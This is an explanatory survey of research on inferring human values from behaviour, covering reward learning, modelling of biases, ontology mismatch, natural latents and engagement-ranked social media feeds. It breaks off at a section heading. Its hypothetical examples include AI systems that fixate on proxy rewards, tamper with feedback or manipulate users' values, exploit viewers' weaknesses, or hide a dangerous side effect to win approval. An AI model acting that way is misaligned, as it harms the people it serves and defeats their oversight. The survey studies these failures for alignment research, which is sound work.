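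*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with a theory on which tiny invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No evidence could favour general relativity over the angel theory, but this needn't matter to physicists, since both theories give the same predictions. With values, the choice matters a great deal. A commenter on the post suggests that an AI might conclude that coffee drinkers would rather not need coffee, or that people who have never tried heroin are making a mistake, since they would want it if they tried it. Either conclusion can fit what people do, given a suitable account of their errors.

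Knowing how someone works inside doesn't automatically tell us what they value. Armstrong imagines a machine whose whole program is to press one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then to press a different button. One could say that it wants to press the first button and the outsider is coercing it, that it wants to press the second and the outsider has freed it, or that the switch changes what it wants. A human brain offers much more evidence, including separate processes for wanting and liking, but someone still has to decide whether liking is better evidence of a person's values than wanting.

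Some commenters on Armstrong's post thought that a few obvious assumptions would be enough. One said that he had picked up a kitchen knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, and that this was reason enough to reject the view that he always does the opposite of what he wants. Another suggested assuming that people do much better by their own values than they would by acting at random. Armstrong agrees that such assumptions rule out many reward functions, but he thinks that far too many would remain. Both sides accept that some assumptions are needed, but neither has shown how many, and Armstrong himself was trying to find enough of them to make the method work.

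### Values that no choice reveals

Mistakes aren't the only source of trouble. *The Pointers Problem* points out that even a perfectly rational person's choices say nothing about how much they value the happiness of people whom those choices will never affect. Let H be the happiness of those people, w the weight that the woman gives it, and r(a) everything else she cares about that depends on her action a. Then

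U(a) − U(b) = [r(a) + wH] − [r(b) + wH] = r(a) − r(b).

The weight w cancels. She could be devoted to these strangers, indifferent to them or hostile to them, and would act the same way.

If she says that she cares, that is behaviour too, and to learn from it an observer has to assume that she is honest and knows her own mind. That assumption is often reasonable, but her other choices can't establish it. This gap in the evidence matters little for a person with limited influence, but much more for a powerful AI system acting on her behalf, because the system might affect many people she can't.

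### Taking the means for the end

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, begin with someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second. They show that mistaking a means for an end can have much more serious results in other situations.

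Their example has three situations, which could describe the father's visits to his daughter. A day at home is worth 0 to him, a day of travelling −1, and a day with her 20. Each day at home, he has a 1 in 15 chance of being able to get away. A visit takes one day of travelling and one day with her, ignoring the journey back. If he goes whenever he can, an average cycle of waiting and visiting lasts 17 days and is worth 19, or about 1.1 a day.

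Suppose an assistant sees him choose to travel and concludes that a day of travelling is worth 2 in itself. It then calculates that his usual cycle is worth 22 over 17 days, or about 1.3 a day, while travelling without ever arriving is worth 2 a day. If it can, it will keep him travelling for the rest of his life, which has a true value of −1 a day, the lowest of any possible plan.

An assistant could easily learn such a reward function. A common method shows people two short clips of behaviour, asks which is better, and assumes that they are judging only the rewards within each clip. Marklund and colleagues suppose instead that people also consider what each clip is likely to lead to. The father would prefer a clip that ends at the airport to one that ends on his sofa, because the airport leads to his daughter. The researchers prove that the method learns expected return instead of reward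 if every clip shows a single step and the comparisons link all the situations. With home set at 0, it would score a day of travelling at 16.8 and a day with his daughter at 18.9. Longer clips give a mixture of the two, and in this example about 13% expected return is enough to keep him at the airport.

The result holds only if what the person really wants is hard to repeat and some step towards it is easy to repeat but worth little in itself. Both conditions hold in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. In a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, an agent trained on a learned reward function stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that gets patients to resist washing their hands for a minute, a normal early step in treatment, and never goes any further.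 They expect a real provider to notice and correct this, but think the AI might then fixate on another step. They also say real learned rewards are unlikely to be the exact mixture their theorem assumes.

### Modelling why people value things

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposes that systems should learn why people value an outcome as well as how much. If Miriam gets a flu vaccine, a standard method may conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. It would be better to represent her as valuing vaccination because she wants to avoid flu. In simplified form, his formula for the value of an outcome *o* is

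V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x),

where r(o) is what *o* is worth for its own sake, and Impact(o, x) is the difference that the person expects *o* to make to some other outcome *x*, weighted by how much *x* matters to them. Suppose having flu is worth −10 to Miriam, being free of it is worth 0, and she thinks that the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. If vaccination is worth nothing in itself, its value to her is 0.15 × 10 = 1.5. If she learned that she was immune, it would fall to 0, although a method that treated vaccination as an end would still book her an appointment.

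The same structure lets an observer predict values a person has never had a chance to show. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because it would threaten the cousin's health and other things nearly everyone values. He argues that an AI could similarly infer that people want to avoid catastrophes that have never happened.

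This is a good account of instrumental values, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies to it, because it assumes that people are fairly rational in pursuing their ends. It also has to start from some things they value for their own sake. An observer who knows that the woman cares about her friends can't infer from this whether she also cares about strangers, since neither concern need be a means to the other. The inferred value may also rest on a mistaken belief. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help someone smoke if they only want to because they wrongly believe it is harmless, and leaves the question open.

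### Building mistakes into the model

Researchers have also tried to model particular mistakes. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) wrote a program that accounts for false beliefs and temptation as well as preferences. Their model of temptation divides the worth of an outcome *d* days away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures impatience. With *k* = 1, $110 in 31 days is worth 110/32 ≈ 3.4 and $100 in 30 days is worth 100/31 ≈ 3.2, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. On the thirtieth day, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so they take the $100.

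In one test, the program was given data on three trips in which a person ate twice at a doughnut shop and once at a vegetarian café. On the trip to the café, the person took a longer route that didn't pass a doughnut shop. A method that ignores temptation infers that the person prefers doughnuts. The program put the probability that the person preferred the café at 59%, because someone who prefers the café but is easily tempted would have a reason to take the detour. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% (with a margin of error of 7 points) also thought the person preferred the café, which shows that many people don't simply count choices.

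An observer who attributes someone's behaviour to the wrong kind of mistake can misjudge their values as badly as one who assumes they make no mistakes. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student was too optimistic about how long the paper would take, but an observer who assumed impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. An AI trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student could have another night of writing.

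Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data instead of choosing them in advance. They simulated twelve kinds of people moving around small grids to reach rewards. Some were rational, others were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or too cautious, and half of the twelve also acted partly at random. A neural network learned how each kind planned. They then measured how much reward an ideal planner would collect by pursuing the goals the system had inferred.

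| What the system assumed | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| People always choose the best action | 67% |
| People are noisily rational | 80% |
| Learn the biases, given the true goals in some tasks | 90% |
| Learn the biases, starting from near-rationality | 86% |
| Learn the biases, with no assumption of rationality | 3% |

The last row comes close to directly demonstrating Armstrong and Mindermann's point. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, the system that made no assumption about rationality predicted 72% of their moves in new grids, while the next best system predicted 64%. The more accurate system still learned almost nothing about what the person wanted.

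Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network planned inaccurately. An exact planning model that wrongly assumed no bias recovered between 88% and 99% of the reward from biased people who didn't act at random, but only 9% from some of those who did. So the loss from a wrong model of a person can be small or nearly total, depending on the error. These grids also made the task easier, because a system could do well just by finding the single best square.

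Skalse and Abate studied mathematically how far people can depart from a method's assumptions before its conclusions become false, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they concluded that very mild errors in the assumed model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. One such error is misjudging how much people discount the future. Suppose someone gives up a treat worth 1 now for something ten days away. If each day's delay reduces an outcome's worth by 10%, the later outcome must be worth at least 2.9 to them, but at 1% a day it need only be worth 1.1. These results concern the worst case, so a system with good prior information about people's goals might do better, as most of Shah and colleagues' systems did.

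People's mistakes and uncertainty can sometimes help an observer work out what they value. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away whichever reward they prefer, but an over-optimistic person heads for the one they like more. According to *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), people also reveal more when they have to decide without knowing the facts. If the father always knew whether his daughter was in trouble, he would fly out exactly when she was, however he weighed a missed crisis against a wasted trip. If he doesn't know, but flies out whenever he thinks the chance is above 10%, an observer who knows what he thinks the chances are can infer that he considers missing a crisis nine times as bad as a wasted trip.

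A model of someone's mistakes can also be used against them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a video recommender whose users finish a video either because it suits their preferences or because it exploits their weaknesses, for instance with cliffhangers. Users finished 77% of the videos chosen by a recommender with information about both, but would have been better off doing something else. They finished only 46% when the recommender always picked the video they would like best, but they benefited from watching. The simulation assumes that exploiting a weakness does the user no good, so it illustrates the danger but doesn't measure how common it is.

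### The assumptions people share

An obvious objection is that people work out what others want every day. They can tell that a man who is red in the face and shouting insults is angry, and that he isn't enjoying it. They often predict correctly what he will do next, and once he has calmed down, he usually agrees with their account. If values couldn't be inferred from behaviour, none of this should be possible.

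Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people work out each other's values from behaviour, and conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People seem to share these because they have similar brains and upbringings. This doesn't refute the result that behaviour alone is not enough to identify values, but it makes the result less discouraging, because an AI system doesn't have to derive the assumptions from behaviour if it can learn them from people.

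Recent work has begun to measure what people assume. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) had people repeatedly choose between two ways of paying themselves and another player, while others predicted their choices. Someone who picks 4 each over 5 for herself and 2 for the other player may be generous, or may just dislike being ahead. Varying the payoffs helps separate these motives. If she gets 2 either way and can give the other player 4 or 5, a generous person gives 5, but someone who only dislikes being ahead has no reason to.

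The predictors' guesses fitted a model in which people start with an idea of what others are typically like and adjust it after each choice. The predictors correctly expected people to care mostly about themselves, as people put about nine times as much weight on their own payoff as on a stranger's. But they wrongly expected people to mind being behind more than being ahead. On average, people minded being ahead more. Shared assumptions can therefore be good enough for ordinary purposes and still be wrong in the same direction for nearly everyone.

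Language models may be a practical way to give these assumptions to a machine, because they learn from an enormous amount of writing in which people explain one another's behaviour. In 2025 Zhining Zhang, Tianmin Shu and colleagues introduced AutoToM, in which a language model suggests what a person might believe and want, and estimates how likely the person's actions would be in each case. If the answer is still too uncertain, the system considers further beliefs or goals. AutoToM outperformed earlier methods on five tests of reasoning about other minds. But the people who wrote the tests decided which answers were correct, so a high score shows that a system interprets behaviour as people do, not that people interpret it correctly.

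A person's agreement with an account of their values is weaker evidence than it seems. In the choice-blindness experiments, people defended choices they hadn't made, so they might also accept a plausible but mistaken account of what they want. Judgements about why people act also differ between cultures. In 1984 Joan Miller found that Americans tended to explain behaviour by a person's character, while Indians gave more weight to the circumstances. Engineers may build their own judgements into a system without noticing. Those who train a system to detect clickbait, for example, have to decide which articles people click on but wouldn't really want to read.

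Shared assumptions are also likely to be least reliable in situations nobody has experienced. Most people who saw the woman open her app every evening and then complain of loneliness would guess that she would rather call her friend. They would probably agree much less about what she would want if an AI system offered to edit her memories or replace her friend with a simulation that always had time to talk.

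## What should an AI do when a person's concept does not match the world?

Even an observer who inferred someone's values perfectly would have learned them in that person's terms, and those terms may not fit the world. An AI can't help the father by searching for the calling his daughter was born for if nobody is born with one. *The Pointers Problem* shows that this difficulty arises even for a person who reasons flawlessly. Wentworth models such a person as choosing the action *a* that maximises

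E[u(X) | do(a)].

Here X is all the variables in the person's world-model, u scores each way those variables could turn out, and E averages over what the person thinks would happen if they did *a*. Most of these variables are latent, including other people's moods and ordinary things such as trees and cars.

The person wants u(X) to be high, but can only calculate its expected value, and will never estimate some of the variables. Wentworth compares a world-model to a short computer program that could generate an endless list but calculates only the entries somebody asks for. The father's world-model implies that millions of people in Mumbai have feelings, though he has never thought about any one of them. He can still want them to be happy, even if their happiness may never affect his choices.

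### Hidden graves and happy ghosts

Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. A few pictures show mass graves, usually on a news broadcast in the background, and the person ranks those worlds low. Other worlds contain a genocide that nobody reports, and their pictures look fine. The AI may conclude that the person objects to news about mass graves. If a world without genocide is worth 5, slightly nicer streets add 1, and a genocide subtracts 100, then a world with nicer streets and a hidden genocide will appear to be worth 6. The AI will choose it, although its true value is −94.

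The AI could instead describe its possible actions and ask the person to rank them. Wentworth gives three reasons this may fail too. The person can't work through all the consequences of an action, their world-model may predict some of them wrongly, and the action may not fit into their world-model at all. A medieval farmer, for example, couldn't usefully approve or reject a plan for genetic engineering.

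Better information would solve the genocide case, but not Wentworth's other case, in which someone wants ghosts to be happy, rather than just wanting to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, an AI that plans with the person's world-model will make bad predictions, because it will expect ghosts to do things. If it plans with its own, more accurate world-model, u is missing an input, so the AI cannot score its plans.

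An obvious reply is that if there are no ghosts, none of them are unhappy, so the AI needn't do anything. Demski accepted this and posed a harder case, in which someone's whole community justifies honesty, hard work and not murdering relatives as ways to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy. If this person learned that there were no ghosts, they would presumably come to believe something else, but they have no reason now to trust whatever that would be. A supporter of shard theory replied that few of a person's values depend on ghosts, so someone who stopped believing in them would still protect their family. That is probably true of most people, but it doesn't address the practices that were specifically for the ghosts. Another commenter pointed out that someone who lights incense for ghosts may also do it to fit in, or because they like incense, and that some of these motives might be worth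 serving.

Demski's example of depression is more realistic. People usually think of depression as a single hidden condition that causes symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that keep one another going. An AI might model every link between those problems and have no variable for depression itself. It could then be very good at treating patients, but the goal "cure depression" wouldn't refer to anything in its world-model. If it instead aimed to convince patients that they were cured, it would do harm.

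In January 2021 Demski separated several problems that people had been discussing under Wentworth's title. They all matter because of *Goodhart's law*, which he takes to imply that an approximation of someone's values is almost never good enough for a powerful system to optimise.

- **Amplified values.** People can't evaluate whole worlds, so it is unclear what it would mean to evaluate them more accurately by the same values.
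- **Compressed pointers.** A system might aim at "whatever people value" without having a full description of it, but its designers would have to specify that aim.
- **Identifiability.** Many different sets of values fit the same behaviour.
- **Ontology mismatch.** The AI's world-model may not contain the things that people value.
- **Wireheading and manipulation.** The AI may tamper with its own feedback, or change people's values to make them easier to satisfy.

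The genocide case belongs mainly under the first heading and the ghost case under the fourth, and they need different remedies. Armstrong has suggested that every terrible world has some flaw that could be explained to a person. If so, competing AI systems could look for objections to each other's plans, and one of them would tell the person about the genocide. This wouldn't help the believer in ghosts, who may already know all the relevant facts and still not know what to want.

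### When the world-model changes

A single agent can face the same difficulty when it learns something new. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose programmers define its goal in terms of its original ontology, the kinds of thing it takes the world to contain. It might, for example, have to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it understands as a fact about how atoms move. If it then learns quantum physics, its new ontology may not include atoms as definite objects, and it no longer knows which states satisfy its goal. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*. The programmers could avoid it by basing the goal on sensor readings, but then the agent might tamper with its sensors.

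De Blanc's solution is to translate each new state *s* back into the old ontology. A map φ gives the probability that *s* corresponds to each old state *o*, and the new state's utility is the average

U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) · U_old(o).

To find φ, a program looks for translations in both directions that make the two world-models agree as closely as possible about what the agent will see and what its actions will do.

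He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that there are five squares. The program matched the old ends with the new ends, and split the new middle square about equally between the old second and third squares. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as one would expect. If it had wanted to stand in the second square, it would now value the middle square about half as much as the new second square, which is less obviously correct.

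This method would do badly with ghosts. The probabilities for each new state have to add up to 1, so every state of a world without ghosts must correspond to something in a world with them. If the believer thinks contented ghosts are quiet, the closest match for a house with contented ghosts will be a house that doesn't creak, so the AI will fix floorboards. De Blanc called the method ad hoc. He also noted that people go through ontological crises, and suggested finding out how they reinterpret their values.

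In *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, the alignment researcher Jozdien imagines meeting an eighteenth-century altruist who is deciding whether to eat meat and asks whether animals have souls. One could explain that the altruist doesn't really care about souls and discuss theories of welfare instead, but the altruist might well walk off. Or one could answer yes or no based on what the altruist seems to want to know, and introduce better concepts if more questions follow. The second approach is more tactful, but it requires deciding for the altruist which property of animals the question is really about. If it is the ability to suffer, the answer for a pig is surely yes, but if it is the ability to reason about right and wrong, the answer is probably no.

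Jozdien worries that AI systems learn concepts only as precisely as their training requires. If engineers aim a system at a vague concept, it could behave well for a while, then learn finer distinctions to which the concept could apply in several ways. Jozdien suggests continuing to train the system on its target as its world-model improves, but this requires a good specification of the target.

Some commenters doubted that people today have much better concepts than the altruist, since "suffering" and "moral status" may be as confused as "soul". One replied that scientific revolutions have become rarer, which suggests that our concepts now fit the world fairly well. Another answered that a theory can predict well and still be wrong about what exists, and that late nineteenth-century physicists were also very satisfied with their theories. The doubt seems strongest for ethics and consciousness,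 where theories make few testable predictions. One suggestion was to compare how each option does under the interpretation least favourable to it, and choose the one that does best. The altruist could then give up meat, which is acceptable whatever "soul" turns out to mean.

### Concepts that different minds share

Wentworth hopes that many human concepts are *natural abstractions*, patterns that almost any mind would find useful. He argues that even an alien would notice that examining one tree tells you something about others. If happiness is like this too, an AI will have its own variable for it, and someone could translate between that variable and the human concept.

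Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when such a translation must exist. Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. Alice's latent variable Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** For someone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- **Redundancy.** Either X₁ or X₂ is enough on its own to work out Λ.

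The temperature of a gas in a sealed container is natural. You can measure it in any small region of the gas, and once you know it, knowing the exact positions of the molecules in one region doesn't help you predict those in a distant one.

If Bob's latent variable also accounts for every connection between X₁ and X₂, it must contain all the information in a natural Λ. By redundancy, X₁ and X₂ each contain the information in Λ, and Bob's variable must contain anything they share. Only natural latents guarantee this. Bob might use X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if she can recover Λ from each of them alone.

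The proof also covers approximate cases. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The second batch is nearly always enough to tell whether heads or tails came up more often in the first, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average (a fair coin toss has 1 bit). The theorem implies that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common in the first batch.

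A ghost's mood would fail the redundancy condition, because even a believer couldn't infer it from one creaking stair. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a translation, which seems correct, but it doesn't specify what the AI should do instead. Wentworth accepts that translation will sometimes fail, though he expects this to be fairly rare, and he wants failures to produce an error instead of a wrong answer.

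The concept of the daughter's happiness probably matches the world less well than temperature does and better than ghosts do. One message is weak evidence of how happy she is, but her spring messages and her autumn messages might each give a similar estimate, so redundancy could hold roughly. Mediation is less likely to hold, because the messages from both seasons also reflect her job, her way of writing and her wish not to worry her father. Her happiness therefore doesn't account for everything they have in common. An AI could predict the messages well with one broad variable for how her life is going and how she writes about it, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it would have a separate variable for happiness.

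In *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a June 2026 post, someone studying this work complains that its examples are nearly always things like gases, dogs and biased coins, and very rarely friendship or goodness. The post proposes test concepts from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness, but doesn't yet apply the mathematics to them. Commenters suggested harder ones, including chairs and honesty. Chairs vary so much in shape that perhaps all they share is being suitable for one person to sit on. Honesty may apply only between beings that communicate as near equals, since hardly anyone would call it dishonest to put down an ant trap. The commenter who suggested honesty worried that a superintelligent AI might see people much as people see ants.

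### How closely do AI concepts match human ones?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that AI models converge on a shared picture of the world as they become more capable. A model represents each word or image as a point in a space with many dimensions, so researchers can check whether two models arrange the same items in similar ways.

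Larger models can look more alike than they are. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that more dimensions raise some similarity scores by chance, and more layers give researchers more opportunities to find a good match. To correct for this, they shuffled the items so that any remaining similarity had to be accidental. After this correction, most of the evidence for overall convergence between vision and language models disappeared. The models still tended to agree about which items are close neighbours, but not about the distances between them.

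In reply, You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, compared the shortest network of links joining all the items in each model. Models increasingly agreed on these links too, so the convergence isn't only local. Agreement weakened when the links also had to have similar lengths, but this test was severe. At its middle setting, a link counted as only 0.37 of a match if its length differed by 1% between two models. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) also cites recent work that translates between models' spaces using only their geometry, without paired examples. That would be hard to explain if the models shared only close neighbours.

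*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar internal structures don't show that two models represent the same thing. A variable for the daughter's happiness and a variable for her cheerful messages could have almost the same neighbours if she usually writes cheerfully when she is happy. The difference would matter only when her messages didn't match how happy she was.

These studies compare models with one another, but how well models match people matters more here. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) examined how more than 40 models represented 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments. The models' groupings matched the human categories fairly well, scoring about 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models were much worse at reflecting which members of a category people find typical, for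 instance that a robin is a better example of a bird than a bat is. For most models, the correlation with human judgements of typicality was below 0.2. The study needed access to the models' internals, so it left out the strongest commercial ones.

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including commercial ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, by giving them 293 abstract nouns and asking what came to mind for each. The models produced more verbal associations than people did, and fewer emotions and other internal states. The best model's pattern of answers across the nouns correlated with the human pattern at only 0.37, whereas two groups of people would reach about 0.97. Larger models were no better. But when the researchers asked the models to rate 751 nouns directly on 14 dimensions such as emotion and morality, the best model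 reached 0.76, compared with about 0.89 for people, and larger models did better. The models apparently have most of this information but don't use it as people do unless someone asks for it.

The remaining gaps between models and people may be largest for concepts related to values. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) had 20 people and five models rate 766 words from Mandarin stories. They then used the ratings to predict how listeners' brain activity followed the storyteller's. Larger models came closer to people, but the biggest differences were in emotion, socialness and whether something is alive. The newest model was GPT-4.1, now well out of date, so the gaps may have narrowed.

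On this evidence, an AI system that talks with people will probably understand roughly what they mean by "happy", and even by "ghost" or "soul". It will be less reliable about borderline cases. Understanding what people mean by "ghost" also isn't enough to decide what to do for someone who cares about ghosts.

### A fixed core, or revisions that people endorse

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, proposed that a person's utility function might apply to a core ontology that never changes. The core defines what kinds of state exist but leaves much of their behavior open, by allowing a range of probabilities where an ordinary model would have one. A more detailed hypothesis about the world must map each of its own states to a core state. The person can then learn chemistry or quantum physics and still value the same core states. An AI would help by using the person's core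 and starting beliefs, and could still outperform them because it has other sensors and a powerful computer.

For ghosts, the result depends on what the core contains. If it contains ghosts, every hypothesis must include something that plays their part, and the AI again ends up fixing floorboards. If it contains only beings that can be happy or unhappy, the believer has only learned that there are fewer such beings than they thought. The second result seems better, but somebody would have to find out which core the person has. The person also couldn't discover that the core itself was mistaken, which Demski's believer in ancestral ghosts seems to do.

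Demski doubts that anyone should impose a general method of translation from outside, because people have preferences about how to revise their own concepts. They revise them all the time, and sometimes find out that something they valued isn't real. He thinks an AI should learn which revisions people endorse, which may differ from how they would actually react. The AI could use a world-model that the person can't follow, as long as the person has good reason to think it tracks what they care about. Patients already do something like this when they trust a psychiatrist's judgement over their own about whether they are still depressed.

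Such an AI would help the believer in ghosts work out what the offerings had meant to them, rather than drop the subject or fake a haunting. The answer might be the memory of a grandmother or a sense of duty to the family. In the meantime, the AI could keep the incense burning, since that takes little effort and is easy to stop. This is close to what a considerate friend would do, and it is a better answer than either a guaranteed translation or a fixed core can give. Its weakness is that the person might adopt the first explanation the AI offers, as with choice blindness. It is also unclear whether reflection reveals what someone values or helps to create it.

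### Finding a concept and caring about it

Richard Ngo objected that Wentworth had combined two separate problems. He argued that a highly capable AI will understand English very well, so people can pick out the right concept in its world-model by describing it, but they must still make the AI care about that concept. Ngo imagined talking to an alien about human happiness until both meant exactly the same thing by it. The alien might still not care whether people were happy, which is quite a different problem from a child believing in ghosts.

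Wentworth replied that even if the right variable exists somewhere in the AI, people have to know which one it is, or have some other way to single it out, before they can build a feedback signal around it. Ngo answered that what counts as singling it out would then depend on the AI. An obedient alien might need only an English phrase, while others might need rewards for good examples, surgery on particular neurons, or thousands of years of selective breeding. He thought this made a "pointer" sound more like a complete plan for alignment. For Wentworth, all four cases share the difficulty of making sure that the phrase, rewards, surgery or breeding picks out what people want and nothing else.

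Language models have made Ngo's first point more convincing, at least for everyday concepts. A person can ask a robot for the butter without defining butter, and it will usually bring the right dish. But Wentworth's main example doesn't depend on any misunderstanding. Suppose engineers train an AI to get a person to press a button as often as possible, and the person promises to press it in return for a design for a fusion power generator. Even if the AI can identify exactly what the person wants, its training gives it no reason to avoid a design with a dangerous side effect that the person is unlikely to notice until after pressing the button.

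## What happens when systems are trained on what people choose and approve?

Companies already train systems to get people to press buttons, like Wentworth's imaginary AI that trades a fusion generator for a button press. Social media companies rank posts by how likely a user is to click, reply or keep watching, and AI companies train assistants partly on which answers users rate highly. Clicks and ratings are often good proxies for what people care about, but a company that sees only these proxies can't easily tell when they are misleading.

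### One more post

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host could refill it, but the guest may be hoping that someone will move the bowl out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, the host could more safely assume that the guest wanted more. A platform faces the same problem even if its goal is its users' happiness rather than profit.

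In their model, a user reading a stream of posts has two selves. The reflective self looks ahead and decides whether to open the app. While it is interested, each post gives it an average benefit of v̄, and after each post it stays interested with probability q. Every post also takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere. The impulsive self reacts only to the current post. With probability p, the post hooks it and the user goes straight on to the next one.

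The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) posts on average and gains v̄ − W from each. The user then keeps reading until a post fails to hook them, which adds p/(1 − p) posts on average, each costing W. This gives

length of visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app. The table shows some results with v̄ = 2 and W = 1.

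| What the platform offers | Length of visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (q = 0.8, p = 0) | 5 posts | 5 |
| Posts that stay interesting for longer (q = 0.9, p = 0) | 10 posts | 10 |
| Posts that are harder to put down (q = 0.8, p = 0.8) | 9 posts | 1 |
| Posts that are harder still to put down (q = 0.8, p = 0.9) | User stays away | 0 |

A platform can lengthen visits to nine or ten posts by making posts more interesting, which doubles the user's benefit, or by making them harder to put down, which removes most of it. The platform can't tell from the length of visits which change it has made. If it keeps making posts harder to put down, visits keep getting longer until the user suddenly quits. This would explain why some of the heaviest users delete their accounts.

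Posts that hook people may also benefit them more. Suppose the benefit of each post is 2 + p instead of 2. The user then does best when p is about 0.55, with visits of about 6 posts and a net benefit of 6.5. A platform that maximised the length of visits would raise p to just over 0.9, where visits last more than 14 posts and the net benefit has fallen to zero. Welfare therefore rises with engagement until visits reach about 6 posts, and then falls.

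The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that some such assumption is unavoidable, and the experiments on phone use suggest that the impulsive self does influence behavior. Actual platforms also have much more information than visit length, including which posts people like and whether they come back.

### What Twitter's ranking showed people

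In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether ranking by engagement gives people what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

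The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the newest ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. They also made readers feel worse about those opponents, by 0.17. When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, people rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06, but among political tweets they rated the ranked ones lower, by 0.18. Twitter had found in its own experiments that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. So for political tweets, what kept people reading differed from what they said they wanted.

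Milli and colleagues also built an alternative timeline for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's ranking and made readers happier. However, it was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side, and less hostile almost entirely because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's ranking.

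People may want this even on reflection, so it isn't necessarily a mistake about their preferences, but their considered answers were not reliably fair-minded. People could answer only "yes", "no" or "indifferent", which left many tweets tied. Breaking those ties in favour of less hostile tweets partly fixed the problem, because people then saw much less hostility to the other side and no more tweets from their own. There were only twenty tweets to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, so the experiment can't show what a whole platform run this way would be like.

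Some kinds of engagement are better evidence of what people care about than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X how much they cared about values such as tradition, caring and security, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts people followed matched their values moderately well (average correlation 0.30). But among these posts, the ones X's ranking promoted tended to express values the person ranked lower (correlation −0.15).

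Replies may be part of the reason. Posts that people liked or reposted tended to fit their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats, probably because people often reply to argue. X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If Epstein and colleagues are right about the cause, X could improve its ranking by giving replies less weight, without surveying anyone. They haven't tested this, and their data on what individuals engaged with came from only 149 people. A replication also found a slightly positive match between the promoted posts and Republicans' values.

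### How ratings become rewards

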